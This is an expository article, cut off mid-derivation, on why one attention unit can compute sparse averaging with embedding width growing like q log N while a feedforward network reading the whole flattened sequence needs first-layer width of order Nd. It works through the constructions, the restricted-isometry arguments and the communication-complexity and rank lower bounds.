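# What attention buys in width: transformers and feedforward networks on sequence tasks

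## Transformers, feedforward networks and the ways of counting width

A feedforward network takes a fixed-length list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to every result, and repeats this in each layer. A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are vectors of numbers that each represent something like a piece of a word or a patch of an image. It moves information between tokens through an operation called attention. Either kind of network can approximate practically any function of a sequence if it is big enough, so finding out what attention is good for means comparing how big each network has to be for particular tasks.

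In one such task, each of the N tokens in a sequence holds a data vector of d numbers and the number of a position in the sequence. At every token, the network must output the data vector at the named position. For example, if token 1 holds the number 7, the first output is the data vector of token 7. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, studied a slightly more general version, sparse averaging (qSA), in which each token names q positions and the output is the average of the q vectors there. They proved that one attention unit can do this, to any accuracy, with internal vectors whose length grows only like d + q log N. They also proved that a feedforward network reading the whole sequence at once needs at least Nd/2 units in its first layer, however many layers follow.

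For N = 2,048 tokens of d = 64 numbers each, Nd/2 is 65,536. Doubling the sequence length doubles that figure, while the base-2 logarithm of N goes from 11 to 12.

### The two architectures

To feed a sequence to an ordinary feedforward network, one joins the N tokens into a single vector x of N times d numbers. The result is a flattened feedforward network, and for most purposes theorists write it as

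$$f(x) = g(Wx).$$

W is the weight matrix of the first layer, with one row for each unit and one column for each input number. The function g covers everything after the first layer. In a textbook network, g would alternate matrices with a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), but the proofs allow g to be any function. Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, point out that g may even contain attention layers. They also give the position numbers directly to g, in any encoding, so that W processes only the data vectors. The network is "flattened" only because of its first layer, where each unit takes a weighted sum over the entire sequence, with separate weights for each position.

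Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer. Its basic part is the attention unit, or head. Write the sequence as a matrix X with one row per token. In the notation of Sanford and colleagues, the unit has three weight matrices Q, K and V and computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(XQK^{\top}X^{\top})\,XV.$$

Row i of XQ is the query of token i, and row j of XK is the key of token j. Both have length m, the embedding dimension. The inner product of query i with key j is a score, so the expression inside the softmax is an N by N table of scores. The softmax exponentiates every score and divides each result by the total for its row, which leaves positive weights that sum to one in each row. Output i is the average of the rows of XV, the values, weighted by row i of the softmax's output.

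A softmax can give a single token a weight arbitrarily close to 1, but never exactly 1. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Scores of 10, 0 and 0 put more than 99.9 per cent of the weight on the first token. To retrieve a named token, it is therefore enough to make its score sufficiently larger than the others in the row.

Attention computes these weights from the input, so they change from one sequence to the next. This is called input-dependent mixing. A convolution or pooling layer also combines tokens, but it uses the same weights whatever the tokens contain, which is called fixed mixing. An attention unit whose Q and K are zero also does fixed mixing, because all its scores are equal and each output is the plain average of all the values.

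A transformer layer usually has several heads running in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues concatenated the heads' outputs and multiplied the result by another matrix. Sanford and colleagues add the outputs, which is equivalent when each head has its own output matrix. A token-wise feedforward layer then applies the same small network to each token separately. The first transformer used 512 numbers per token, eight heads with queries and keys of length 64, and a token-wise layer with 2,048 hidden units. None of these weight matrices grows with N, because every position shares them.

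Numerical precision also has to be fixed. If a single coordinate could hold a real number with unlimited digits, one could pack a whole sequence into it, and a bound on m would mean little. Sanford and colleagues therefore give every number p bits. Their sparse averaging construction needs p to grow only like the logarithm of (q/ε) log N, where ε is the permitted error. With unlimited precision, they can drop the log N from the embedding dimension. This assumption is worth checking in every theorem. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can compute in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, and they warn that varying technical assumptions of this sort can reverse a result.

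### Telling positions apart

The attention unit defined above is permutation equivariant, meaning that shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. It therefore cannot return "the vector at position 7", since nothing marks any token as the seventh. A flattened network can, because position 7 has its own columns in W.

Transformers get around this with positional encodings, vectors that identify the position and that the designer adds or appends to the token. Vaswani and colleagues added sines and cosines of different frequencies, and found that encodings learned in training gave nearly identical results. The length of the encoding matters most for the theory. A one-hot encoding represents position i with N coordinates, all zero except the i-th. It separates positions perfectly, but it gives every token N extra numbers, which eliminates any advantage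 in width.

The encoding can be much narrower if the vectors are only nearly orthogonal. For N random vectors with entries of plus and minus one, scaled to length one, a constant times log N coordinates are enough to keep all pairwise inner products at most 1/2, while each vector's inner product with itself is 1. A softmax can amplify that gap. Averaging over q positions at once takes on the order of q log N coordinates. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) treats both the one-hot and the near-orthogonal encoding. At fixed precision, the number of coordinates must grow at least in proportion to log N, because N distinct labels take log₂ N bits.

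The pointers, meaning the positions that a token names, also need an encoding. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues append to each token the code of its own position and the codes of the q positions it names, so the pointers are already in the form attention needs to compare them with the keys. This helps the transformer. They defend the choice by arguing that earlier layers would learn a useful encoding in practice, and that their bounds against other architectures hold however those architectures process the pointers. That seems fair for a comparison between architectures, but it is less reassuring about what one attention layer would learn from raw position numbers.

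### Existence without size

The classical theorems on neural networks do not help with any of this. Cybenko and Hornik showed around 1990 that a feedforward network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to any accuracy, given enough hidden units. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this a density statement and notes that it gives no information about the size of the network, the values of its weights, or how an algorithm might find them.

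Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved the counterpart for transformers. With trainable positional encodings, two heads of embedding dimension 1 and a token-wise layer of four hidden units are enough to approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on such a region, whatever N and d are, but the network in the proof is very deep. The proof cuts the input space into small cubes of side δ, uses attention to give each token a value that identifies the cube containing the whole sequence, and uses token-wise layers to look up the output for each cube. There are (1/δ)^{Nd} cubes, and the construction uses on the order of N times as many layers as cubes. With ten tokens of one number each and δ = 0.1, there are already ten billion cubes.

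Yun and colleagues also show that this size is unavoidable in the worst case, since a continuous function without further structure may have an unrelated value on every cube, and the network has to store them all. They compare their result with an earlier construction for a residual network (a feedforward network with skip connections) on the flattened input. For functions that respect permutations, the transformer needs fewer parameters by a factor of N!. For general functions, the two parameter counts are of the same order, dN(1/δ)^{Nd}. Over all continuous functions, then, both architectures need impractically many parameters, and a difference between them can only appear on tasks with more structure. The result also shows that a statement about width is uninformative unless the depth is fixed. The sparse averaging result for attention, for instance, concerns a single attention unit.

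### Three questions

Since both architectures can represent everything in the limit, three questions remain, and an answer to one does not carry over to the others.

The question of representation is whether a small network for the task exists. Answering it requires both a construction, which shows that a certain size is enough, and a lower bound, which shows that no network below a certain size will do. A representation separation exists when the construction for one architecture is smaller than the lower bound for the other. Sanford and colleagues proved such a separation for sparse averaging.

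Gradient descent starts from random weights and follows the slope of the error, and it may never reach the small network whose weights a mathematician wrote down by hand. Wang and colleagues studied whether training finds that network for sparse token selection, the version of the task with one query for the whole sequence. They used the population loss, which is the average error over the entire data distribution, as if training data were unlimited.

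A learning separation is a proof that one architecture learns a task with fewer steps or fewer examples than another. The number of examples an architecture needs to learn a task is its sample complexity. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues isolate sample complexity by allowing every architecture unlimited computation. Their task is sparse token regression (qSTR), in which each output is an unknown function of the q named tokens.

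Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025), in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, find that universality results for transformers often don't address the second and third questions. This gap matters, and the standard example is parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers cannot learn parity once the inputs are long enough, and in experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, small transformers failed to fit even their training data.

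The same experiments included a task similar to the opening one, in which the model receives a list and an index and must return the entry at that index. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers with four layers and a width of 256 on lists of 8 to 256 entries. The transformers learned to return a single entry but not to look up several and combine them, for instance by taking their parity, although those tasks are easy according to five of the seven theories. With reasoning switched off, none of five pretrained language models solved even the single lookup at length 128. Across the whole suite, predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. Altabaa and colleagues say this is partly because many of the "easy" predictions rest on handmade constructions, which training is not guaranteed to find. There is some evidence that training does find the construction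 for sparse averaging. When Sanford and colleagues trained a single attention unit on that task, with 20 tokens and q = 3, its attention weights were similar to those in their construction.

A flattened network of unlimited width can represent the right function and still need a number of examples proportional to Nd to learn it.

### What counts as width

The width of a flattened network is the number of units in a layer, counted over the whole sequence. For the first layer, this is the number of rows of W. The width of a transformer is counted per token. With one head, it is m, which Wang and colleagues call "width" and Sanford and colleagues call the embedding dimension. With H heads, it is m times H, and in proofs that track precision, this is multiplied by p to get a number of bits. So "logarithmic against linear" compares the transformer's width per token with the flattened network's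 width for an entire layer. Counted over all N tokens, a transformer layer has N times m numbers, which makes it no smaller than a layer of the flattened network.

The per-token count does, however, measure how much information one token can send or receive in a single step of attention. Sanford and colleagues motivate their model with the largest version of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, which had a context of 2,048 tokens, an embedding dimension of 128 and token-wise layers of dimension 12,288. It thus had a long context, narrow communication between tokens and plenty of computation within each token. The researchers take this pattern to the limit by counting a transformer as small if its size grows more slowly than any fixed power of N, and by letting the token-wise feedforward layer compute any function of the p-bit numbers in one token, without counting that function's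 complexity.

That last convention strengthens a lower bound against transformers, because the bound holds even if each token has unlimited computing power, but it weakens a construction, because the free function may hide a large network. In the sparse averaging proof, this function is a look-up table that turns positions and pointers into keys and queries, and the stated width does not include the table. The arbitrary g on the feedforward side is also free, but it appears only in a lower bound, where this does not weaken the result. Because *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does count the parameters of the feedforward parts, its results look different. For some tasks, a transformer with too few heads needs a number of parameters exponential in N.

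Free computation within a token is also harmless only as long as m stays well below N. Yu and colleagues show that a single head with an embedding dimension of Nd or more can copy the entire sequence into one token and leave the remaining computation to the feedforward layer, in which case attention only flattens the input.

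## How one attention unit averages a few chosen tokens

In the formal definition of sparse averaging by Sanford and colleagues, token i consists of a data vector z_i of d numbers with length at most 1, a set y_i of q different positions between 1 and N, and its own position number i. The required output at token i is

$$\mathrm{qSA}(X)_i=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j\in y_i} z_j .$$

A network approximates the task to accuracy ε if its output lies within distance ε of this average at every token and for every possible input. This is a worst-case standard, so a network fails if its error exceeds ε for even one combination of positions. The sets may overlap in any way, so all N tokens may list the same three positions, or each may list different ones.

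An attention unit whose values are the data vectors solves the task if row i of its softmax puts a weight of about 1/q on each named position and almost none on the others. The geometric problem is then to find N keys and, for every possible set of q positions, a query whose scores are equal on the keys at those positions and clearly lower on all other keys.

### Scores and the multiplier

In the construction, the key of position j is a position code u_j, a list of r entries that are each +1/√r or −1/√r. The designer draws the signs at random once and then keeps them. Each set y has a query vector w_y with

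$$\langle w_y,u_j\rangle = 1 \ \text{ for } j\in y,\qquad |\langle w_y,u_j\rangle|\le \tfrac12 \ \text{ for } j\notin y .$$

A token-wise layer before the attention unit turns token i into the list (z_i, αw_{y_i}, u_i), where α is a fixed multiplier. The matrices V, Q and K then only copy out the first, second and third parts, respectively. The embedding dimension m is therefore d + 2r, and r can be as small as a constant times q log N.

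The multiplier matters because a lead of 1/2 has little effect in a softmax over many tokens. With N = 1,000 and q = 3, for example, all 997 other positions could reach the highest score they are allowed.

| Multiplier α | Weight on each named position | Total weight on the other 997 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 69.1% |
| 16 | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 22 | 33.1% | 0.55% |

Sanford and colleagues set α to 2 log(4N/ε), with the natural logarithm, and round up. For ε = 0.1 this gives 22. The general calculation is short. Each named position contributes e^α to the softmax's denominator and every other position at most e^{α/2}, so the others together receive at most

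$$\frac{N-q}{q}\,e^{-\alpha/2}\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{4q}.$$

All data vectors have length at most 1, so moving that much weight to the wrong tokens shifts the output by at most twice that weight, or ε/(2q). In the example, the shift is at most 0.011, well below the permitted 0.1. Doubling the sequence length adds only 2 log 2, about 1.4, to the multiplier.

The proof uses the rest of the permitted error for rounding. If the stored query is within ε/(4α) of the ideal one (about 0.0011 here), each multiplied score moves by at most ε/4, so the ratio of any two attention weights changes by at most a factor of e^{ε/2}, which is 5 per cent here.

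### Why the sum of the codes is a poor query

For q = 1, the query can be the code of the named position. For larger q, the query can be the sum of the q codes if they are one-hot. This sum doesn't work with short codes, because they overlap slightly and the softmax magnifies the overlaps.

Suppose the three named codes have inner products of 0.2 (first and second), 0 (first and third) and −0.1 (second and third). Their sum then scores 1.2, 1.1 and 0.9 on the three keys. After multiplication by 22, the softmax gives the three tokens about 90, 10 and 0.1 per cent of the weight, rather than a third each. Longer codes overlap less, but the overlaps must shrink in proportion to 1/(αq) to be harmless, and the required length of a random code grows with the inverse square of the tolerable overlap.

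Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021) had earlier shown, in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, that a single attention unit with fixed weights can reproduce any sparse pattern of attention if its inputs can be chosen freely. They compress the table of desired scores by random projection, and the resulting queries are in effect weighted sums of the keys, so the scores are only approximately right. The dimension in their theorem is proportional to q² log N divided by the square of the tolerated error in the scores. It also includes a factor of the square of the logarithm of how small the unwanted weights must be, which is about (log N)² for averaging.

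For N = 1,000 and q = 3, with named weights that agree to within about 10 per cent and unwanted weights as small as in the example above, their formula gives roughly 76 million coordinates, whereas one-hot codes would need 1,000. Constants in such theorems are often very loose, and Sanford and colleagues don't state theirs, so it is fairer to compare growth rates, q² against q. The earlier theorem also limits how many tokens may attend to the same position, which sparse averaging does not.

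The remedy is to add the codes with unequal coefficients. In the example, coefficients of about 0.81, 0.95 and 1.09 give a score of exactly 1 on all three keys. In general, let U_y be the matrix whose columns are the q named codes. The query

$$w = U_y\,(U_y^{\top}U_y)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

scores exactly 1 on each of them, where **1** is a list of q ones. It remains to show that the inverse exists for every set y, and that the query does not accidentally score high on one of the other N − q keys.

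### Restricted isometry

Both follow from a property that *Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candes and Tao, 2004) introduced for error correction. The problem was to recover a message from an encoded version in which a few unknown entries were corrupted. The proof required a vector with prescribed inner products with a few columns of a matrix and small inner products with all the others. An attention query for a set of positions must meet the same conditions.

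N vectors in fewer than N dimensions cannot all be orthogonal, but any small group of them can be nearly so. Let U be the matrix with all N codes as columns. In the version that Sanford and colleagues use, U has the (q, δ)-restricted isometry and orthogonality property if

$$(1-\delta)\|v\|^2\le\|Uv\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|v\|^2,\qquad |\langle Uv,Uv'\rangle|\le\delta\,\|v\|\,\|v'\|$$

for all v with at most q nonzero entries and all v′ with at most 2q nonzero entries, in different places from those of v. The first condition means that a combination of up to q codes has nearly the length it would have if the codes were orthogonal. The second means that combinations of separate small groups barely overlap.

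Random signs have this property with positive probability once r is at least a constant times (q log N)/δ². For a single group of codes, the probability of a bad overlap falls exponentially with r. There are 166,167,000 sets of three positions among 1,000, and at most N^q sets of q positions among N, so r has to grow like the logarithm of that bound, q log N, to make it unlikely that any set fails.

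The proof takes δ = 1/4. The first condition then keeps the eigenvalues of U_yᵀU_y between 3/4 and 5/4, so the inverse exists and the coefficients stay moderate. The second condition limits the scores of the other keys only collectively. For any q keys outside the set, the squared scores sum to at most q/9. Most of these scores must therefore be small, but a single key could score as high as √q/3. When q ≥ 9, that key could score as high as a named position, and the softmax would then give it equal weight in the average.

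Candes and Tao remove such exceptions by subtracting a second vector that scores 0 on the named keys and matches the first vector's scores on the exceptional keys. The subtraction may create new exceptions elsewhere, but these are smaller, so repeating the step gives a convergent series of corrections. The final query still scores 1 on the named keys and at most δ/(1 − 2δ) on any other key, which is 1/2 for δ = 1/4. The query's length is at most 2√q.

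Wang and colleagues omit the corrections from the query but still state the uniform bound, although the Candes and Tao lemma they cite allows exceptions. This does little harm to their training results, which assume that q is constant. When q is fixed, choosing a smaller δ keeps every score low, and this makes the code longer by a constant factor.

Work on search engines suggests that no choice of keys would work with fewer than q log N coordinates, at least with a comparable gap between the scores. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) studies documents and queries represented by vectors of length 1, with one query for every set of k documents among n. It measures quality by the margin, the distance by which relevant documents score above a threshold and irrelevant ones below it. No choice of vectors, in any dimension, achieves a margin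 much above 1/(2√k) for all sets at once. A dimension of order k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient to get within a constant factor of that limit.

Sanford and colleagues' queries, rescaled to length 1, have a margin of at least 1/(8√q), which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The q log N coordinates they use are therefore close to the minimum for a margin of this size. Fewer coordinates would mean a smaller margin, which requires a larger multiplier and finer rounding.

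### Trading coordinates for digits

With unlimited precision, the margin can be arbitrarily small, so Sanford and colleagues can use an embedding dimension of order d + q. They place the keys on the curve (t, t², …, t^{2q}), with a different value of t for each position. The convex hull of these points is a cyclic polytope, and any q of its corners form a face. Some hyperplane therefore touches the polytope at the q named keys and has all the other keys strictly on one side. The query is the direction perpendicular to that hyperplane.

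One can write the query down explicitly. Let t be the position number itself, add a constant coordinate to each key, and for the named positions a, b and c take the polynomial

$$P(t)=1-(t-a)^2(t-b)^2(t-c)^2 .$$

P has degree 6, so its seven coefficients form a query whose score on key t is P(t). The score is exactly 1 at the three named positions. At any other position, the three distances are positive whole numbers and at most two of them can equal 1. Their product is therefore at least 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, so the score is at most 1 − 2² = −3. Because this leaves a gap of at least 4, a multiplier of 3 is sufficient.

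This construction requires high numerical precision. At position 1,000, the last coordinate of the key is 10¹⁸, which takes about 60 bits, and the query's coefficients must be accurate enough for terms of that size to cancel and leave a remainder of 1. For general q and N, a coordinate needs about 2q log₂ N bits, so the log N factor is now in the length of each coordinate instead of the number of coordinates.

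Rescaling the numbers does not help. For keys on this type of curve, scaled to length 1, Bangachev and colleagues derive a guaranteed margin of (2n)^{−2k}(2k)^{−1/4}, or about 10⁻²⁰ for n = 1,000 and k = 3. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) also concludes that such a construction needs infinite precision in general and is not feasible in practice.

Even with unlimited precision, the dimension m cannot be arbitrarily small. Sanford and colleagues prove that m must be at least about q for units in which the key depends only on the position and the query only on the position and the pointers, as in both of their constructions. Flat surfaces in m dimensions can divide N points in at most about N^{m+1} ways, while sparse averaging requires a separate division for each of the roughly N^q sets of q positions when q is small. Bangachev and colleagues restate older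 results showing that 2q + 1 coordinates, including the constant one, are always enough to separate the sets, and that fewer are not enough once N is at least 3q + 1. For q = 3, this gives the seven coordinates above.

Bangachev and colleagues also used gradient descent to train such vectors directly for sets of two. With the sigmoid loss, a common loss function, they obtained a positive margin in a dimension close to the minimum of five, almost regardless of the number of documents. With the InfoNCE loss, the dimension they needed grew with the number of documents.

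### Why the width must grow with q

A lower bound for attention must cover every choice of keys, queries and token-wise layers. Sanford and colleagues obtain one from communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute a function of both their inputs. *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (2026), which applies the method to tasks where several tokens interact, summarizes the strategy. One shows that a small attention layer would let the two parties solve the task by exchanging few bits, and that the task requires many, so the layer cannot be small.

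The standard hard problem is set disjointness. Alice and Bob each hold a subset of the numbers 1 to n and must find out whether the subsets share a number. Andrew Yao's 1979 work shows that any deterministic protocol needs at least n bits in the worst case, so they can do no better than having Alice send her entire set.

This follows from the 2ⁿ pairs in which Bob's set is exactly the complement of Alice's, all of which are disjoint. If two of these pairs produced the same exchange of messages, then combining Alice's set from either pair with Bob's set from the other would produce it too, and the protocol would answer "disjoint" for both mixed pairs. But Alice's two sets differ, so the sets in at least one mixed pair overlap and that answer is wrong. The protocol therefore needs at least 2ⁿ different exchanges, which takes n bits.

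The next step turns a disjointness problem with n = q into an instance of sparse averaging with one-dimensional data. The first 2q positions form q pairs, (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and token 2q + 1 lists one position from each pair.

- Alice controls the pointers of token 2q + 1. If the number i is in her set, the token names the odd position 2i − 1. Otherwise it names the even position 2i.
- Bob controls the data. The odd position 2i − 1 holds +1 if i is in his set and −1 if not. Every even position holds −1.

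The published proof has an indexing slip here, which does not affect the result. The average for token 2q + 1 includes a +1 only for numbers in both sets. If the sets are disjoint, the correct average is exactly −1, and if they overlap, it is at least −1 + 2/q. If a transformer's error is at most 1/(2q), Bob can tell the two cases apart by checking whether its output is above or below −1 + 1/q.

Now suppose that a transformer with one attention unit of embedding dimension m and p-bit numbers solves the task to that accuracy. Alice runs the token-wise layer on token 2q + 1 and sends Bob the result, which is m numbers of p bits each. Bob knows all the other tokens, so he can compute every key and value, apply the softmax and read off the answer. Sanford and colleagues have Alice send only the query, but Bob also needs this token's own key and value, and all three follow from the same mp bits.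 Since disjointness needs q bits,

$$mp\ge q .$$

The bound allows unlimited computation in the token-wise layers because Alice and Bob may do any amount of work on their own.

Sanford and colleagues describe their construction as optimal up to factors of log q and log log N. The bound above leaves more room than that, because the embedding dimension in the construction contains a full log N. A simple count accounts for it. If two different pointer sets gave token i the same mp bits, the unit would produce the same output for both, whatever data the other tokens held, and for some data that output would be wrong. The mp bits must therefore distinguish all the possible sets, which means

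$$mp\;\ge\;\log_2\binom{N}{q}\;\ge\;q\log_2\frac{N}{q}.$$

For N = 1,000 and q = 3, the counting argument gives a minimum of 28 bits and the disjointness argument only 3. But the disjointness argument still works when a transformer has skip connections, as practical ones do. These pass a token's original contents around the attention unit to the next layer, which then receives the pointers directly. The counting argument fails in that case, because attention might output the same summary for every pointer set and the next layer might do the selecting. The disjointness argument needs one more message, in which Bob sends the output of attention back to Alice and she completes the computation, and the bound becomes 2mp ≥ q.

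An attention unit needs width to identify the tokens, and averaging them adds nothing to that requirement. When q = N, there is only one possible set, and the unit needs no queries to average it. The required mp is largest for sets of about half the tokens, where it must grow in proportion to N. At fixed precision, one attention unit therefore keeps its logarithmic width only if q stays small as the sequence gets longer.

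### The price of the look-up table

The construction's weak point is the look-up table that produces the queries. The stated width leaves this table out, although it has one entry for every set of q positions. For N = 1,000, that is 166 million entries if q = 3 and more than 10²³ if q = 10. A network that stored the table would be far larger than the flattened networks it is meant to improve on.

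The queries can also be computed without a table. The formula with the inverse only requires solving a system of q equations, which is a small computation when q is small. Wang and colleagues suggest, without proof, that a transformer could carry out the inversion with width proportional to d + q log N and a depth that grows extremely slowly, like log log log N + log log(q/ε). For large q, the corrections of Candes and Tao would also be needed.

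They avoid the problem in their own model by supplying the finished query as part of the input. Attention then only has to compare the query with the position codes, and a multiple of the identity matrix is enough for that. This simplification is reasonable for studying training, but it removes the hardest part of the task for large q, which is turning a list of positions into one vector that selects them all.

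In Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues' setup, the tokens contain q separate position codes that are not yet combined into one query, which suggests averaging with q heads instead of one. Each head uses one of the codes as its query, retrieves one token, and contributes 1/q of it to the output. The codes need only be nearly orthogonal in pairs, so order log N coordinates are enough for each, and the token-wise layer has to look up N codes instead of every combination. The total width of the heads is then of order q(d + log N) instead of d + q log N, because every head carries its own copy of the d data coordinates. When d is large, this adds noticeable width, but the addition is still tiny compared with N for small q.

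For q = 1, no table is needed, because the ten binary digits of a position number, written as +1 and −1 and divided by √10, give a usable code for up to 1,024 positions. Two different codes differ in at least one digit, so the named position's score exceeds every other score by at least 0.2. Multiplying the scores by 55 increases this gap to at least 11, as in the first example, and the 999 other tokens together receive less than 1.7 per cent of the weight.

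## Why a feedforward network on the whole sequence must be wide

Suppose a flattened network reads three tokens that hold one number each, and its first layer has only two units, which compute z₁ + z₂ and z₂ + z₃. Both sums are 0 for the data (1, −1, 1) and also for (−1, 1, −1), so every later layer receives the same two zeros and the network gives the same output for both inputs. If the task is to return the number at the position given by a pointer, the correct outputs for these two inputs have opposite signs, whichever position that is. The best compromise is to output 0, which is wrong by 1 each time.

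Different weights would only change which pair of inputs collides, because two units give two equations in three unknowns. Such equations always have a nonzero solution, and that solution and its negative collide.

The first layer also receives the pointer, but this does not help. Each unit computes a weighted sum, and the pointer adds the same amount to that sum for both inputs. The weights on the data are fixed regardless of the pointer, whereas in an attention unit the pointer determines them.

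### The worst case

Sanford and colleagues extend this argument to sparse averaging. Their theorem covers every network of the form g(Wx) and every q up to N/2. If the error is at most 1/(2q) on all inputs, W has rank at least Nd/2, so the first layer has at least Nd/2 units.

1. Set the data vectors of the first q − 1 tokens to zero. The other N − q + 1 tokens still hold (N − q + 1)d numbers, which is more than Nd/2.
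2. Suppose that the rank of W is below Nd/2. There are then more free numbers than independent equations, so some data vectors u_q, …, u_N, not all zero, contribute nothing to any first-layer unit.
3. Rescale these vectors so that the longest has length 1. The data u and −u are now both valid inputs, and they produce identical first-layer outputs.
4. Let every token j from q onwards name the positions 1 to q − 1 and its own position j. The first q − 1 vectors are zero, so the correct output at token j is u_j/q for one input and −u_j/q for the other. Where u_j has length 1, these are 2/q apart.

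Since the network's output is the same for both inputs, it is at least 1/q away from one of the two correct answers.

The proof establishes a stronger result than the theorem states, with a forced error of 1/q instead of 1/(2q) for any rank below (N − q + 1)d. Wang and colleagues state the width in this stronger form for their version with one query. For N = 2,048, d = 64 and q = 3, the stronger bound raises the minimum width from 65,536 units to 130,944. For q = 1, the minimum is the full Nd, and a network even one unit narrower has a worst-case error of at least 1. A network that always outputs zero does equally well, because no data vector is longer than 1.

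With q = 1, each token in step 4 points to itself, so the task is to copy the input. A network that outputs Nd independent numbers has to carry Nd numbers. The version with one query has the same minimum width even though it outputs only one vector of d numbers, because the pointer may refer to any position and the first layer has to preserve all of them. The bound therefore reflects more than the number of outputs.

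Because g is arbitrary, adding depth, changing the activation function or using attention in the later layers cannot recover a difference that the first layer has removed. The theorem requires all the data to pass through W, so it does not apply to a network with a skip connection from the raw input to a later layer, but that connection itself carries Nd numbers.

The proof also relies on real-valued data vectors. If every entry were +1 or −1, a single unit with weights 1, 2, 4, 8, ... would produce a different sum for every sequence, and an unrestricted g could decode it. For N = 2,048 and d = 64, that sum would take 131,072 bits. With such data, one has to limit the units' precision and count bits, as Sanford and colleagues do for the memory of recurrent networks. When every token points to itself, all 2^{Nd} sign patterns need different first-layer outputs, so w units of p bits each must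 satisfy wp ≥ Nd. At 16 bits per unit, the minimum is 8,192 units, which is much less than 131,072 but still grows in proportion to N.

Text is discrete in this way. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, however long the vector that represents it. The number of bits in the sequence therefore determines the minimum width for text, and the factor d in the theorem overstates that width.

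### The average error

A worst-case theorem leaves open whether a narrow network fails often or only on a few contrived inputs. Wang and colleagues address this for the version with one query, with independent standard Gaussian data and a uniformly random set of q positions. They prove that any network with at most Nd − 1 first-layer units has an expected squared error of at least

$$\frac{N-q}{Nq(N-1)} .$$

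With so few units, there is at least one direction v of length 1 in the Nd-dimensional space of data that W maps to zero. The component of the data along v is a standard Gaussian number, independent of everything that reaches the later layers. The correct output contains this number multiplied by the average of v over the named positions. The network cannot predict that term, so its error is at least the term's variance. Averaging over all sets of q positions gives

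$$\frac{N-q}{Nq(N-1)}+\frac{q-1}{Nq(N-1)}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{N}v^{(i)}\Big\|^2 ,$$

where v^{(i)} is the part of v that belongs to token i. The second term vanishes when these parts cancel, for example when v is the difference between the same coordinate in two tokens. Wang and colleagues' bound is what remains. A network with Nd − 1 units and an ideal g would reach it exactly.

For N = 200, d = 5 and q = 3, the values in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the bound is only about 0.0017. A network that always outputs zero has an error of d/q, or about 1.67, which is a thousand times as large, as expected when the bound is for a network that lacks one direction out of a thousand. Wang and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a feedforward network needs width of order Nd even to approximate the task, but the theorem supports this only if "approximate" means an error below roughly 1/(qN).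 The theorem alone does not rule out an error of 0.002 for a network of half the full width.

A small extension of the argument excludes this. Suppose that q = 1 and that the first layer has w units. W then maps at least Nd − w perpendicular directions to zero. Each of them has length 1, spread over the N tokens in some way, and the pointer selects one token at random, so each direction contributes exactly 1/N to the expected squared error. The Gaussian components along different directions are independent, so the contributions add up:

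$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\frac{Nd-w}{N}\;=\;d-\frac{w}{N}.$$

With no units, the error is d, and halving that error takes half the full width. For larger q, the same addition gives a total of at least (Nd − w) times Wang and colleagues' bound. The table shows the lowest possible errors for N = 200 and d = 5.

| First-layer units | Error for q = 1 | Error for q = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 0.825 |
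| 900 | 0.5 | 0.165 |
| 999 | 0.005 | 0.00165 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

For q = 1, each missing direction adds 1/N to the loss, whichever direction it is, so no choice of W does better than a simple one with the same number of units. A network with 500 units can do no better on average than one that stores the first 100 tokens and outputs zero whenever the pointer refers to a later token.

The transformer in Wang and colleagues' experiments used 175 numbers per token, 170 for the position code and 5 for the data. A flattened network with 175 first-layer units would have an error of at least 1.36 for q = 3, which is 82 per cent of the error from always outputting zero. The logarithm's benefit is small at this sequence length, because a one-hot code for 200 positions would have used 200 numbers, only 30 more than their code.

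Calculations of this kind also work when training examples, rather than units, are scarce, and Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues use one to bound sample complexity.

The graded bound depends on the data filling all Nd dimensions evenly. If the tokens were strongly correlated, the first layer could keep the directions in which the data vary most and lose little. Similarly, if at most k of the Nd numbers are nonzero, a random matrix with on the order of k log(Nd) rows has the restricted isometry property for differences between such inputs, so it maps different inputs to different outputs. An unrestricted g could then recover the whole sequence from far fewer than Nd units. Independent Gaussian data are the least favourable case for the feedforward network in this respect.

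### A network that reaches the bound

The lower bound would be less informative if real feedforward networks needed far more than Nd units. For one query they don't. Suppose that every data number lies between −C and C, and that the pointer is a one-hot vector, so that its entry e is 1 at the named position and 0 elsewhere. Two ReLU units then multiply a data number x by e exactly:

$$e\,x=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-C(1-e)\big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(-x-C(1-e)\big).$$

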